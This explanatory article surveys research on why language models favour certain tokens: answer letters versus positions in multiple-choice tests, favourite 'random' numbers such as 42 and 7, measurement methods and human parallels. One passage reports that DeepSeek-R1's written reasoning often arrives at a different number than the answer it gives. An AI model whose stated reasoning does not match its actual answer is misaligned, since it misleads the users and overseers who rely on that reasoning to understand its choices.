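# Unexplained token preferences in pretrained language models and how to trace them to training data

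## What is a token preference, and when does it count as unexplained?

A large language model writes text one small unit, or token, at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well, such as when a user asks for a random number, a coin flip, or any one item from a list. In these cases models usually lean towards particular letters, digits or words, often heavily, and researchers can seldom say which part of a model's training is responsible.

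Satla and Nagaraj (2026) report a clear case in *Labels, Sources and Routes*. They showed models four labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, in changing orders, and told them in the prompt that the labels were opaque identifiers and that any of them would do. Command, a model from Cohere, picked RV in 47 of 48 usable replies. RV's place in the list made little difference, as Command's picks fell on the four positions 10, 15, 13 and 10 times. Grok 3, from xAI, instead picked whichever label came first, 50 times out of 50. Command's preference for RV is extreme, but uneven choices were common. They appeared in 743 of the 1,053 label tests that Satla and Nagaraj could score, across dozens of model versions.

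The preference for RV may come from its being a common abbreviation in American English, which ZK is not, but showing that this explanation is correct is much harder than thinking of it.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually between 50,000 and a few hundred thousand. A program called the tokenizer splits text into these tokens, though not always where a reader would expect. For example, Krishnamurthy (2026) notes in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* that "123" may be a single token while "124" is two. In most vocabularies, "17" with a space in front is a different token from "17" without one. Ansari (2026) warns in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that scoring only one of the two gives a plausible but wrong answer, and nothing in the output shows the mistake. *The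 Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) lists seven tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that are all the letter A if spaces and capitals are ignored, and eight that are B. Calculating the probability of "A" therefore requires adding up the probabilities of the forms in which the model might write it.

At every step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

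p(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)]

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. Only the gaps between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose A and B are equally good answers, and A has a logit of 2.0 while B has 1.5. The gap is 0.5, so A is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as probable as B. If no other token has any probability, A gets 1.65/2.65, or about 62%, and B gets 38%. A gap of 3 would give about 95% and 5%. Other tokens usually have some probability too, so researchers commonly divide each option's probability by the options' combined probability before comparing them.

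The program that runs the model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Users can make the probabilities more or less even with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 1, the example stays at 62 to 38. At 0.5, the gap between the two logits doubles and the split becomes 73 to 27. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the token with the highest logit approaches 1.

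This limits what we can conclude from Command's preference for RV. Satla and Nagaraj requested a temperature of zero, where a gap of 0.5 and a gap of 5 both produce the same label every time. Their count is good evidence that RV ranked first in nearly every ordering, but we can infer little from it about the size of RV's lead. For random numbers, Ansari avoids this problem by computing the probabilities directly from the model instead of sampling. That requires access to the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers it uses to calculate its logits, and companies do not release the weights of many commercial models.

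### Pretraining, base models and post-training

The model's weights start out random. During pretraining, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it. The cross-entropy loss measures its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.48 if that probability was 62% and 0.97 if it was 38%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

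Suppose a certain stretch of text occurs 100 times in the training data, followed 62 times by A and 38 times by B. A model that always predicts 50–50 there has an average loss of 0.693 per prediction. A model that predicts 62–38 has an average loss of 0.664, and no other split does better. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) gives the general result that, for a model flexible enough to represent any function, the loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the empirical next-token distribution. This distribution is the share of a context's occurrences in which each token follows. Pretraining therefore doesn't reward even-handedness for its own sake, and a model that had learned its training data perfectly would favor one token over another wherever the data does.

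A base model has only been through pretraining. It continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Post-training is all the later training, which turns the base model into an assistant. Post-training for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, included supervised finetuning (imitating example answers), preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that succeed).

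Base and finished models are less distinct than their names suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then "midtrained" on 100 billion more. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. A last stage trained it to handle long documents. Since a model called "base" may have gone through all these stages, a preference found in it did not necessarily come from ordinary web pages, and anyone comparing base and finished models has to check what the base model was trained on.

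### Measuring a preference

A token preference is a model's tendency to give one token more probability than others that the task makes equally good. It is measured against an even split. Ansari treats the even split as a standard of calibration, since a model with no reason to favour any option should spread its probability over all of them. Satla and Nagaraj use it only as a reference point, because a model that always replies RV has still done what the prompt asked. The disagreement largely disappears when we consider what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a random number wants the result left to chance, so a model that always gives the same number has failed. Someone who asks for any label on a list loses nothing by getting the same one each time, so the model's preference is not an error.

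In some tests, the experimenter has to make each option correct equally often. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, picked 1,000 exam questions so that each of the letters A to D was correct 250 times. The model llama-30B still answered A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

Researchers often measure this unevenness with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. The 62–38 split differs from an even one by 0.12 on each option, so the distance is half of 0.24, or 0.12. Ansari describes this figure as the share of probability on the wrong options, and moving 12 percentage points from A to B would make the split even. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The maximum distance from an even split is 0.5 for two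 options and 0.75 for four.

On this scale Command's label choices score 0.73, close to the maximum of 0.75. Grok 3's label choices score 0.10, about the average for fifty throws of a fair four-sided die, because small samples are rarely perfectly even. Its 16 picks of MP, its most frequent label, therefore need not reflect a preference. But the same replies score 0.75 when we count the positions Grok chose instead of the labels.

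### The test for a human analogue

People wrote most of the text that models learn from, so some of a model's odd habits are ones that people have too. A preference has no obvious human analogue when no known human habit matches it in both direction and size.

Models that favour the answer labelled A are not copying the human tendency to favour options near the top of a written survey's list, because the models' preference is for the letter rather than the position. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that models still favoured the A option when it was moved to random places in the list. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for five known biases of survey respondents, such as the tendency to agree with whatever statement is put to them. No model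 matched people on all five, even though the test was whether answers shifted in the human direction, with little attention to how far. Every model also changed its answers in response to typos or scrambled letters of a kind that does not sway people.

Models favour the number 7, as people do, but far more strongly. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Satla and Nagaraj asked models for a number from 1 to 10, and 7 was the most common answer for 38 of 43 versions. On average, a version gave its favourite number in 94% of replies. Some of the excess must come from the requested temperature of zero, which pushes any favourite towards 100%, and the two ranges differ slightly. A fair comparison would use the human percentages and the model's probabilities at temperature 1, though it would still compare many people, each answering once,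 with a single model.

"No known habit" also depends on what psychologists have thought to look for. The blog post *The taste test and confounding variables* quotes the abstract of a 1983 experiment by Woolfolk, Castellan and Brooks, in which sixty people tasted the same cola from two cups marked L and S and overwhelmingly reported that cup S was better. Few people would have predicted a human preference for S over L, and before the experiment a model with the same preference would have looked quite alien. Perhaps people choosing among ZK, MP, RV and QT would favour RV too. New experiments could therefore reveal a human analogue for a model's preference without any change in the model.

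A good match with a human habit also would not reveal how the model acquired the preference, partly because the human habit may itself lack an agreed explanation. *A short note on number preference* (Gauvrit and Delahaye, 2011) describes two research traditions on the number 7 that had largely ignored each other. On the cognitive account, people try to give an answer that looks random, and 7 stands out because it has no special property, such as being even, a power of two or at either end of the range. The cultural account draws on things like the prominence of 7 in the Bible and the fact that the favourite number is 9 in Nigeria and 3 in Turkey. Gauvrit and Delahaye think a working theory needs both accounts.

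The same output can also have several causes. A model might favour 7 because its pretraining text records many people saying 7, or because it learned the habit in post-training from example answers that people wrote. Its resemblance to human answers could also be a coincidence. We therefore can't identify the cause from the resemblance alone.

A preference is unexplained until someone shows which part of the model's training or construction produced it, whether or not people have the same preference. Preferences that people don't share are harder to explain, because researchers start without even a first guess at the cause.

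### Where a preference could come from

The usual first explanation for a token preference, "the training data", is too coarse to be of much use. Zheng and colleagues considered it for answer letters, but found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes from the same family, which were trained on the same data. They could only speculate about interactions between the data, its order, the model's size and the training settings. These are the main candidates, and they can combine. For example, a mild preference from the text could grow into a strong one during later training.

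- Overall token frequency: a model may favour tokens that are common across its training text as a whole, whatever the context.
- Frequency in a particular context: a token may be unremarkable in general and yet follow one specific phrase, such as "pick a random number", far more often than its rivals do.
- The tokenizer: the probability that a model gives to a string of characters can depend on whether the vocabulary holds that string as a single token, an effect that, according to *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), does not seem to fade as training goes on.
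- Starting weights and architecture: *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that models with random weights, before any training at all, keep predicting the same token for unrelated inputs, in one case 58.5 times as often as chance would allow.
- Post-training: Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that tuned models collapse onto a single output and do worse than their own base models in every family they could compare, whereas *RBCorr* (2026) reports that tuned versions usually spread their answers over the available labels more evenly than base versions do.

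## Do models favour certain answer letters, or only certain positions?

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the first option is labelled A, so a model that answers A too often may favour either the letter A or whichever option comes first. Anyone looking for the cause needs to know which, because a preference for the letter could come from how often A appears in the training text, while a preference for the first option would have more to do with how the model handles lists.

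*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example of how such a preference can decide an answer. The researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order, and Phi-3-mini correctly answered A. They then rotated the options so that heat moved to B, then C, then D. Phi-3-mini still answered A each time, which now meant electrical, solar and light respectively. Heat received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability in these three orders, so the meaning of the options had some influence, but A received the rest. Rotating the options cannot show whether the letter or the position was responsible, because the first option is called A in every rotation.

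### Tests that separate the letter from the position

Zheng and colleagues made the best-known attempt to separate letter preference from position preference, using models from 2023 and earlier. They calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C and D, then took the standard deviation of the four figures. This should be close to zero for a model with no preference for any letter or position, but for many models it was far higher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, llama-30B scored 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A and 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

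Their first test shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. If GPT-3.5 favoured a particular position, such as the third, shuffling would spread that advantage across all four letters, and the standard deviation would fall. On MMLU it fell only slightly, from 5.5 to 5.1 percentage points, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it rose from 3.3 to 3.7. In the second test, they removed the labels and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option in full. The standard deviation fell to 1.0 on MMLU and 0.6 on ARC-Challenge. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letters were a main cause of the bias, and that position had a smaller and less regular effect.

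But GPT-3.5 was an unusually clear case. Across all 20 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, removing the letters lowered the average standard deviation on MMLU from 12.4 to 6.0, so about half of the unevenness remained. For some models the standard deviation rose, from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama 2 13B and from 4.1 to 4.9 for Llama 2 70B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that preferences for letters and for positions may partly cancel out in these models. For example, if a model favours the letter A but is biased against the first position, it will show little bias on ordinary questions, and removing the letters will reveal the bias against the first position.

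Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran a version of the shuffling test on 11 models, moving each letter together with the text of its option. The bias rose or fell by such different amounts that they could not rule out an effect of position. They also replaced the letters, first with common symbols ($, &, # and @) and then with rare tokens, including the section sign and a Cyrillic letter. Accuracy fell for every model, and most models became more biased. When they shuffled the rare symbols, or the option texts beneath them, the bias changed unpredictably. This last experiment used only three of MMLU's subjects, so some of the unpredictability may be noise. Even so, bias among rare symbols is hard to explain if models simply learned which letters tend to be correct in exams, because exams hardly ever label answers with symbols like the section sign.

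Alzahrani and colleagues also found that the bias shrank when they left the letters in the question but scored each model on the probability it gave to the text of each option. Zheng and colleagues had used the same kind of scoring for open models when they removed the letters, so their test changed both the question and the form of the answer. Part of the improvement they saw may therefore have come from no longer making the model answer with a letter. That still fits a preference for certain letters, since such a preference would act when the model has to write one.

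Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a cleaner design in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. They asked each question twice and counted how often the chosen option changed. One test kept the options in place but relabelled them from D to A, so a preference for positions alone could not change the answer. Another reversed the order of the options but let each keep its letter, which ruled out a preference for letters alone. Position mattered more in 17 of 18 comparisons for the three commercial models, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5. On MMLU, for example, GPT-3.5 changed 24% of its answers when the letters changed and 31% when the positions changed. The chat versions of Llama 2 showed no consistent pattern.

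For GPT-3.5, this seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues. The two teams used different releases of the model, but they also measured different things. Wei and colleagues counted answer changes in either direction, and reversing the list can change many of a model's answers even if the model favours neither the top nor the bottom. Zheng and colleagues measured how unevenly the model treated the letters. GPT-3.5 could therefore have been very sensitive to order even if most of its consistent preference was for certain letters.

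Later tests have not settled how much of the preference is for letters and how much is for positions. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, tested Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with the labels removed, with the options shuffled, and with both changes. They measured how far its choices were from an even split, with zero meaning perfectly even. The figure started at 0.0191 and fell to 0.0101 without labels, 0.0033 with shuffled options and 0.0018 with both changes. The larger drop from shuffling does not by itself show that position mattered more than labels, because shuffling also spreads the correct answers more evenly, which would make even an unbiased model's choices more even. With both changes, accuracy dropped from 67.6% to 23.8%, slightly worse than guessing, so the nearly even split in that condition may only mean that the model's answers had stopped depending on the question.

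Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) used *MORABLES*, a test about the morals of fables, and found that changing the answer labels made little difference overall, though some open models favoured particular labels. So letters and positions both matter, and how much each matters depends on the model and on how the question is asked.

### Which letters do models favour?

If models favour certain answer letters regardless of position, the simplest explanation is that those letters are more common in English. Among the first four letters, A is the most common in ordinary spelling, followed by D, C and B. If this explanation is right, all models trained mainly on English text should favour the letters in roughly that order.

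Wei and colleagues counted the answers that six models gave on ARC, where the correct answers were spread fairly evenly across the options. The Llama 2 models are the chat versions.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 22.6% | 26.5% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 18.3% | 26.3% | 28.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0% | 27.8% | 29.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.5% | 29.5% | 30.2% | 21.9% |
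| Llama 2 7B | 57.4% | 20.0% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% | 42.0% | 43.4% | 13.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.2% | 31.8% | 41.7% | 19.3% |

The prediction fails. Five of the six models chose A less often than any other letter, even B, although A is the most common of the four letters in English and B is the rarest. The smallest Llama 2 model has almost the opposite preference to the next size up, although Meta pretrained both on the same data, with the same letter frequencies.

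The same model can also favour different letters in different tests. Alzahrani and colleagues moved the correct answers on MMLU to each letter in turn and found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored highest when the answer was B, with 69.4%, against 30.8% when it was A. On ARC, the same model chose A for 57% of its answers. The differences in questions and prompts were apparently enough to reverse the preference. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that llama-30B avoided C when given no examples and favoured C when the prompt included five solved questions.

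Preferences are not completely unstable. Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's preferences were moderately similar across subjects when the format stayed the same. But a letter's overall frequency in the training data is fixed, so it cannot explain on its own why a model favours A in one prompt and B in another. Frequencies in particular contexts might explain this better. A model could have learned that certain letters are common after certain kinds of question, and a change of format would then change which frequencies apply.

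Models show similar habits when they write questions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write multiple-choice questions about school subjects and news articles, and five models that can process images write questions about pictures. Llama models mostly put the correct answer at A on school subjects and pictures, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models towards B and C. Nearly all the models underused D. These placements were fairly consistent within a family, unlike the answering preferences of the older Llama models.

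When Tang and colleagues had the models write the options without letters, the correct answers shifted towards first place. The letters had therefore led some models to put the correct answer first less often than they otherwise would have. This supports Zheng and colleagues' suggestion about Llama 2 that letter and position preferences can work against each other.

Tang and colleagues also found that a small classifier could predict the position of the correct answer better than chance from the models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) on the question alone, before the model had written any options. In Llama 3.2 3B, they then altered these activations using the average difference between activations on questions where the model put the answer at A and those where it put the answer at B. In the most effective setting, over 22% of answers that would have been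 at A moved to B. At least in this task, then, the position of the correct answer is partly determined before the model writes any letter, which a fixed bonus for the letter A at the final step could not explain.

### How often answers change, and where they land

Many studies summarise a model's bias in a single number that measures how unevenly its answers are distributed across the letters. Ok and colleagues proved that one such number is the product of two separate quantities.

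They ask every question once for each rotation of its options. A question with four options therefore has four orders, and each option appears once in every position. A question is stable if the model picks the same option, such as heat, in all four orders, and flips otherwise. If the model answers A every time, the question flips, because A stands for a different option in each order.

A stable question cannot make the letter counts uneven. If the model picks heat every time, its four answers are one A, one B, one C and one D, and this is true even if heat is wrong. All the unevenness has to come from questions that flip. Let F be the flip rate, the share of questions that flip, and let g(r) be the share of the answers to those questions that fall on letter r. With K options, letter r's share of all answers is

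f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r)

The first term comes from the stable questions and the second from the ones that flip. Subtracting an even share, 1/K, from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × [g(r) − 1/K]

Each letter's distance from an even share is thus F times its distance among the flipping questions alone. A standard deviation is built from these distances, so it scales in the same way:

SD(f) = F × SD(g)

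SD(f), the pooled spread, measures how unevenly all the answers are distributed. SD(g), which Ok and colleagues call the positional skew, measures how unevenly the answers are distributed on the questions where the order made a difference.

Suppose a model flips on 40% of questions, and its answers to those questions are 40% A and 20% each B, C and D. These shares differ from 25% by 0.15 for A and −0.05 for each of the others. The average of the four squared differences is 0.0075, and its square root gives a skew of about 0.087. Multiplying by the flip rate of 0.4 gives a pooled spread of about 0.035. Counting all the answers gives the same result. The stable questions add 15 percentage points to each letter, and the flipping ones add 16 to A and 8 to each of the others. The totals are 31%, 23%, 23% and 23%, which have a standard deviation of about 0.035.

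Suppose a second model flips on only 10% of questions but answers A for 85% of those, with 5% for each other letter. Its skew is 0.346, four times the first model's, and its flip rate is a quarter of the first model's. The totals are again 31%, 23%, 23% and 23%, so they don't distinguish the two models, even though the first often changes its answer with a mild lean towards A and the second rarely changes its answer but usually picks A when it does. Ok and colleagues found almost the same pooled spread, from opposite combinations of flip rate and skew, in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of physical common sense and Llama 3.2 3B on a test of logic.

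Total variation distance behaves the same way. In the first model, it is 0.15 among the flipping answers and 0.06 overall, again 0.4 times as much.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any model, but only if every option appears equally often in each position. When researchers ask each question in only one order, stable answers can also make the counts uneven, for example because the exam has more correct Cs. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing accuracies instead of counting letters. Ok and colleagues showed that, under balanced orders, the standard deviation of those accuracies is also the flip rate times a second quantity, in this case how much the accuracy on flipping questions varies with the letter of the correct answer. A lower standard deviation can therefore mean fewer changed answers, a weaker lean, or both. The counts by Wei and colleagues are closely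 related to the flip rate and do not measure the lean.

### What the two quantities depend on

Ok and colleagues calculated both quantities for 41 open model versions on 12 benchmarks. The versions came from seven families, had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and included base and post-trained models.

Combinations of model and benchmark with higher accuracy usually had lower flip rates. Across all combinations, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95, where −1 would mean that the more accurate of any two combinations always had the lower flip rate. The rank correlation between accuracy and skew was only −0.33.

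Some of the link between flips and accuracy is unavoidable. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K answers, so a model with 90% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 40% of them. On two-option questions, this limit alone would produce a correlation about as strong as the one Ok and colleagues observed. On four-option questions, the limit has no effect at accuracies of 75% or below, and the correlation in that range was still −0.88.

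A second result suggests that flips happen when a model is undecided. Ok and colleagues looked at the gap in probability between the model's two leading options in the original order. In a typical case, a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time. A narrow gap also helped predict flips among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the greater stability of correct answers can't fully explain the pattern. In the radiator example, heat and the first option were close enough for a moderate preference to decide between them.

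The skew resembled each model's option-letter prior, the probability that it gives each letter regardless of the answer attached to it. Ok and colleagues estimated this prior from 5% of the questions and compared it with the letters that the flipping answers landed on in the other 95%. On four-option benchmarks, the typical cosine similarity was 0.87, where 1 means that the same letters are favoured in the same proportions and 0 means no relation. When they scrambled the letters of the prior, the similarity was −0.10. Dividing the model's probabilities by the prior reduced the skew by about a third on average and the flip rate by only about 2%. Dividing by a scrambled prior made the skew larger.

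This is good evidence that a model's preference is consistent, since its preference on a small sample of questions predicts its preference on the rest. It is weaker evidence that the preference is for letters. Rotation moves the options but leaves the labels in place, so A is always first, and what Ok and colleagues call a letter prior may partly be a preference for the first position. They acknowledge that the two coincide in this design. Separating them would require calculating the flip rate and the skew for lists with shuffled labels, like those in Zheng and colleagues' first test.

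Ok and colleagues found hardly any lean in the newest models they studied, three closed OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) tested on 535 MMLU questions. The pooled spread was below 0.004 for all three, about a ninth of the spread in the worked example, and a deliberately cautious statistical test found no skew in any of them. Two of the three changed their answers about as often when a question was repeated with the options in the same order as when the order changed. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, changed its answer 1.7% of the time when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it changed. Older tests of commercial models did not measure this ordinary variation, so it may account for some of the sensitivity to order they found.

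We can't infer that the preference has disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol flipped on only 3.6% of the questions, or about 19, which is too few to judge a skew well. When a model is nearly certain of the answer, a lean towards one letter can hardly affect its choice. Such a lean is easier to detect when there is no reason to prefer one label over another, as in Satla and Nagaraj's tests, most of which found uneven choices.

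### Do people have the same habits?

The ARC answer key gives a small sample of where test writers put correct answers. Of its 1,165 four-option questions, 53% have the answer at B or C, and A is the least common. GPT-3.5 chose B or C more often than that, about 60% of the time. It answered roughly three-quarters of the questions correctly, so most of its choices matched the key, and the excess must come from the questions it got wrong. The key doesn't establish that its writers favoured the middle, because a perfectly random key of this length would be at least as uneven about one time in six. These figures therefore don't show that GPT-3.5 picked up a human habit and exaggerated it. A preference for the middle also doesn't fit Llama 2 7B, which chose A 57% of the time and never chose D.

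Reordering the options can change people's test results, but Alzahrani and colleagues, citing research on school exams, note that the effect is usually small. Survey respondents tend to favour options near the top of a written list, but *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models' cultural values, summarises work showing that people who hear the options tend to favour the last one. It also cites researchers who doubt that favouring the first option has much practical effect on questionnaires. Since language models process written text, the closest parallel would be a preference for the first option. The commercial models in the table chose A least, so they don't show this preference.

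Some of the models that Tang and colleagues tested come closer to the human pattern, because they put the correct answer first more often when the options have no letters. This similarity is only in position, so it doesn't help explain why Qwen3 tends towards B when letters are present. Tang and colleagues compared the models with an even 25% for each letter. Giving teachers the same writing task would show whether people also neglect D.

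## What do models pick when every answer is equally good?

A request for a random number, a random letter or a coin flip has no correct answer, so the model's preference decides the result.

Jang and colleagues made five such requests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 200 times each at temperature 1. At that setting, each answer's share of the calls estimates the probability the model gives it. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a whole number from 1 to 100. It gave only 15 different numbers, whereas 200 fair draws would produce about 87. It picked 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10. It picked the letter G in 47% of calls and heads in 85% of coin flips. Its decimals between 0 and 1 averaged 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from a fair generator, but they all fell between 0.27 and 0.76, which is only about half of the range.

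GPT-4o also picked A over B in all 200 calls when the prompt did not say how often to choose each. The gap between the two logits was 6.5, which makes A about 665 times as probable as B. Jang and colleagues then told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The gap grew to 14.75, or about 2.5 million to one, and GPT-4o again picked A in every call. When they swapped the percentages, it picked B in every call. A prompt that favoured B was therefore enough to override the preference for A, but GPT-4o never produced the requested mixture.

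### Forbidding the favourite

Jang and colleagues repeated three of the requests, this time naming GPT-4o's favourite answer and ruling it out. GPT-4o obeyed every time and moved to a new favourite. When it could not pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls, and only 20 of the 99 remaining numbers appeared. Without 7, it picked 3 in 71% of calls. Its letter choices were more spread out. Without G, it picked K most often, but in only 15.5% of calls, and 22 of the other 25 letters appeared.

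With 42 forbidden, 37 was far ahead of the other numbers, whereas an even distribution would have given each about 1%. An explanation that covers only 42, such as its fame as the answer to the meaning of life in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't account for the preference for 37. G is closer to being a single exception, though K still had almost four times an even share.

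It is less clear whether 37 was already the second most common choice before the ban. If the ban removes 42 and leaves the logits of the other numbers unchanged, softmax divides 42's probability among them in proportion to their original probabilities. To reach 52% this way, 37 would have needed about 12% of the original replies, or roughly half of the 45 that were not 42. Jang and colleagues do not report how those 45 replies were distributed. If 37 was rarer than that, the wording of the ban must have changed the scores, and the preference for 37 comes from the new prompt rather than from a fixed ranking. Comparing the probability of 37 under the two prompts would settle the question.

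### Different models have different favourites

Jang and colleagues also asked five other models for a number from 1 to 100, again 200 times each.

| Model | Favourite | Share of replies | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

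Models differ both in which number they prefer and in how strongly they prefer it. GPT-5.4 gave far more varied replies than GPT-4o, though 73 still came up 11 times as often as it would by chance. A model with a strong preference in one task may not have one in another. When asked for a fair coin flip, Gemini 3 Flash came within six percentage points of an even split, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same side every time.

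Models agree more on a favourite number when the range is short. Ansari calculated the favourites of instruction-tuned open models with up to 8 billion parameters, in 33 combinations of model and prompt format. The favourite was 3 in 30 combinations for the range 1 to 5, and 7 in 28 combinations for 1 to 10. For 1 to 20, the most common favourite was 14, in only 12 combinations. For 1 to 100, the favourite was 42 in 13 combinations and 73 in six.

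*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) has the largest set of samples, with 100 calls for each combination of six models, seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures, or 75,600 calls in total. Overall, the models most often picked 3 from 1 to 5 and 7 from 1 to 10, while 37, 47 and 73 were among the most common picks from 1 to 100. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73, so it did not share GPT-4o's strong preference for 42. This may be partly because the two studies worded their requests differently.

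Taking more samples added few new numbers. At a temperature of 0.8, GPT-4o-mini gave eight different numbers from 1 to 100 in 100 calls and only ten in 1,000. Higher temperatures also made little difference to some models, such as Mistral 7B. A higher temperature always makes the probabilities more even, but Coronado-Blázquez left the settings that discard improbable tokens at their default values, which may have removed the rarer numbers before the draw. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which numbers a model favours than of how improbable the others are.

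The language of the request could change the favourite. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, DeepSeek-R1 favoured 5 in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 8B favoured 8 in both Chinese and Russian. Even at a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in every English call, but in only 57% of French calls and 34% of Japanese ones. For 1 to 5, Gemini favoured 3 in most languages and 1 in Japanese. A digit usually looks the same in all of these languages, so a fixed bonus for the token 7 could not produce such differences, and the preference must depend on the surrounding words.

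### Reasoning does not make the choice random

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Coronado-Blázquez could read the steps that preceded each number. The model often proposed rolling dice, running a Python function or counting the letters in a random word, and it sometimes went through about 40 candidates before answering. In one case it made up seven coin flips, converted them into a binary number and got 74. Yet its answers were only slightly more varied than those of the other models, and far less varied than a real random number generator's output. The number at the end of its reasoning often differed from the one it gave, so the reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it chose its answer.

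A test by Jang and colleagues shows why such procedures fail. They told GPT-4o to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose between A and B, with every number up to 0.7 meaning A. If the numbers were random, this would give the intended mixture of 70% A and 30% B. But GPT-4o preferred middling decimals. All its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time, even though it followed the procedure correctly.

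### Choices other than numbers

Models also favour some answers over others when they can answer in their own words. Jang and colleagues asked four small open models five open-ended survey questions, 200 times each. One question was which US city the respondent lived in. A model doesn't live in any city, so no answer is more correct than another, but a model imitating Americans in general should name large cities more often.

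Entropy measures how varied a model's answers are, and it can be converted into a number of equally common answers. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were as varied as 28 equally common cities. For Qwen3-8B the figure was about 1.5, so a single city must have made up at least 87% of its answers. When the question was about occupations, Qwen2.5-7B's answers were only as varied as two equally common jobs.

These favourites depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers drew one of ten paraphrases at random for each call, the variety of Qwen3-8B's cities rose from 1.5 to about 11. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Qwen3-8B therefore doesn't seem to have one preferred city regardless of wording. Different phrasings probably lead to different favourites, as different languages do for numbers.

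Models can also prefer some answer labels to others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced the option letter B with I in survey questions, and shuffled the order of the answers and the letters attached to them. Small models that had favoured A now favoured I. The researchers had predicted this because "I" begins English sentences even more often than "A" does. A preference for A can thus be part of a wider ranking that includes letters not usually used as labels.

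### What people pick

The best-known experiments on human number choice date from 1976, when the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. About 28% picked 7. When they asked other people for a number from 20 to 29, about 28% picked 27. But when the range was 70 to 79, only 15.5% picked 77. Kubovy and Psotka thought this was because 77 seemed too obvious.

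The writer Ian Leslie describes two further variations in a newsletter about chatbots and the number 7. The share who picked 7 fell to about 17% when the range was 6 to 15, and to about the same level when the range was 0 to 9 but the experimenter casually added "like 7". Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people want to give an answer that looks spontaneous and aren't drawn to 7 itself. In their version of the cognitive account, people rule out even numbers, multiples of 3, the ends of the range and perhaps the middle, which leaves 7. This can't be the whole explanation, because 17% is well above the 10% that an even split would give.

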